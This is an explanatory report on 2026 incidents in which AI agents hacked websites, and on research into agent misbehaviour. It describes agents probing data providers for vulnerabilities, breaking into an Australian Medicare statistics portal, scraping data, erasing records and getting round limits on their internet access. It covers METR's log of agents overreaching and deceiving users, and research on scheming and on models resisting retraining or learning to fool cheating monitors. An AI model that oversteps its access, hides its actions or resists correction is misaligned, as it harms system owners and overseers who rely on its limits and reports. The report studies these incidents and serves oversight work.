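Some of the best evidence comes from agents that were only collecting information. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a public service that checks web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to get round limits on their internet access. On 6 March, one agent requested Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly. When that failed, it tried two increasingly roundabout ways to get them.

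In May and June, agents went further and probed three public data providers for vulnerabilities. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that one agent was trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent seven probes after normal requests failed. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three cases to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. They saw few probes and no sign that any had worked, though their records are incomplete.

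An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Australia's disclosure that the agent had reached non-public information. Mint identifies the site as a portal for Medicare statistics that held no individual medical records. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities 12 weeks later, on 10 September. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that those attempts happened during testing.

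The total number of targets is larger, but most of the activity was milder. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 targeted websites between March and September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the FBI's crime statistics. Most of the data was public, but the agents also looked for exposed configuration files, tried to create accounts and used tactics to erase records. Reuters (2026) reported that agents had also used more than ten other websites to communicate, which did not amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam.

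These cases show that agents sometimes break into systems even when nobody has set them a hacking exercise. They are weaker evidence that agents override rules in work that nobody scores. According to Mint, the Medicare agent was being trained to do medical research online, and every training task is scored. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs. It is also unclear which safeguards were running.

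A third explanation, that agents push past obstacles to finish their task and have no goal beyond it, fits these cases better than the first two. Such an agent might probe a university library for a photograph and leave once it had the photograph. It could still do great damage. Scientific American points out that agents with broad goals and real-world access can cause harm without an agenda of their own. People could reduce that harm by giving agents narrower tasks, less access and permission to fail, but these measures would not satisfy an agent that wanted control for itself.

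### METR's log of 44 incidents

Evidence from real use would best distinguish between the explanations, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits (overreach) and on what it did to avoid being found out (deception).

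Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. These figures come from a copy of the log that predates the July break-in.

Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. METR believes that most of those 24 happened in real use. These real-use cases are the strongest evidence that agents also misbehave outside tests, and they show agents being deceptive during ordinary work.

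The log cannot show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked the most interesting cases and does not know how many tasks went well. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from reports by Anthropic, which may have more to do with how much the company publishes than with how its models behave. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, assigned the detailed severity scores, although seven of the cases involved that same model. Companies may also have missed worse incidents or not disclosed them.

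In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) address the same problem for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that tests can produce scheming that might never occur in real use, so they search public sources for real cases. This avoids artificial set-ups but finds only cases that somebody noticed and posted, so it will miss the most successful scheming.

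### Reasoning about future training

A system seeking lasting influence would have reason to protect its aims from retraining, while an agent that cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to. A model that tried to resist retraining would therefore be better evidence than another break-in for telling these two explanations apart. The 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus is only weak evidence of influence-seeking, because the researchers had told the model about the conflicting training objective and given it a chance to escape. The evidence would be stronger if a model brought up retraining on its own.

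Much would also depend on which goals the model was protecting. It might protect the goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. That reasoning would also make good behaviour in training harder to interpret, because a model protecting its own goals could behave identically to one that shared its developers' goals.

### How the field responded

In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Platformer, the signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond people's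 ability to understand or control the systems, so their case depends more on the pace of AI research than on any break-in.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to slow down. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, explained why in comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Each company thinks that stopping alone would hurt it a lot and achieve little, because its competitors would carry on. The same problem exists between the United States and China. If everyone would stop provided the others did, it would help if they all knew this. Hashim thought an agreement would need work on a treaty, talks with China and technology for checking compliance.

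Some investors called the letter's talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that leading companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals. The signatories' employers could benefit from such rules, but many signatories would lose money if their own companies slowed down, so self-interest does not clearly explain why they signed. Nate Soares, who fears the worst outcomes, thought the letter did too little and came too late.

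The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for finding out what went wrong. Companies would log every serious incident and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. The July inquiry could do none of this because its terms excluded training and the investigators had no access to the main model.

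Cotra also wants companies to change how they train models. If developers reward models for hacking in some exercises and punish them for it in others, the models may learn to avoid getting caught. She would remove the exercises that reward hacking, and she would not train models using the monitors that detect cheating, since the models could learn to fool the monitors. She calls these measures a minimum and does not expect them to be enough.

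She opposes two reactions that might seem cautious. One is to stop testing how well models can hack, which would leave people ignorant of what the models can do. The other is to lock away the model that led the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, in a statement quoted by Astral Codex Ten. That keeps the model from attacking anyone else, but it also prevents the most direct test of the competing explanations, which is to give the same model solvable tasks, human reviewers or an easy way to report trouble, in a properly isolated sandbox, and see whether it still breaks out.
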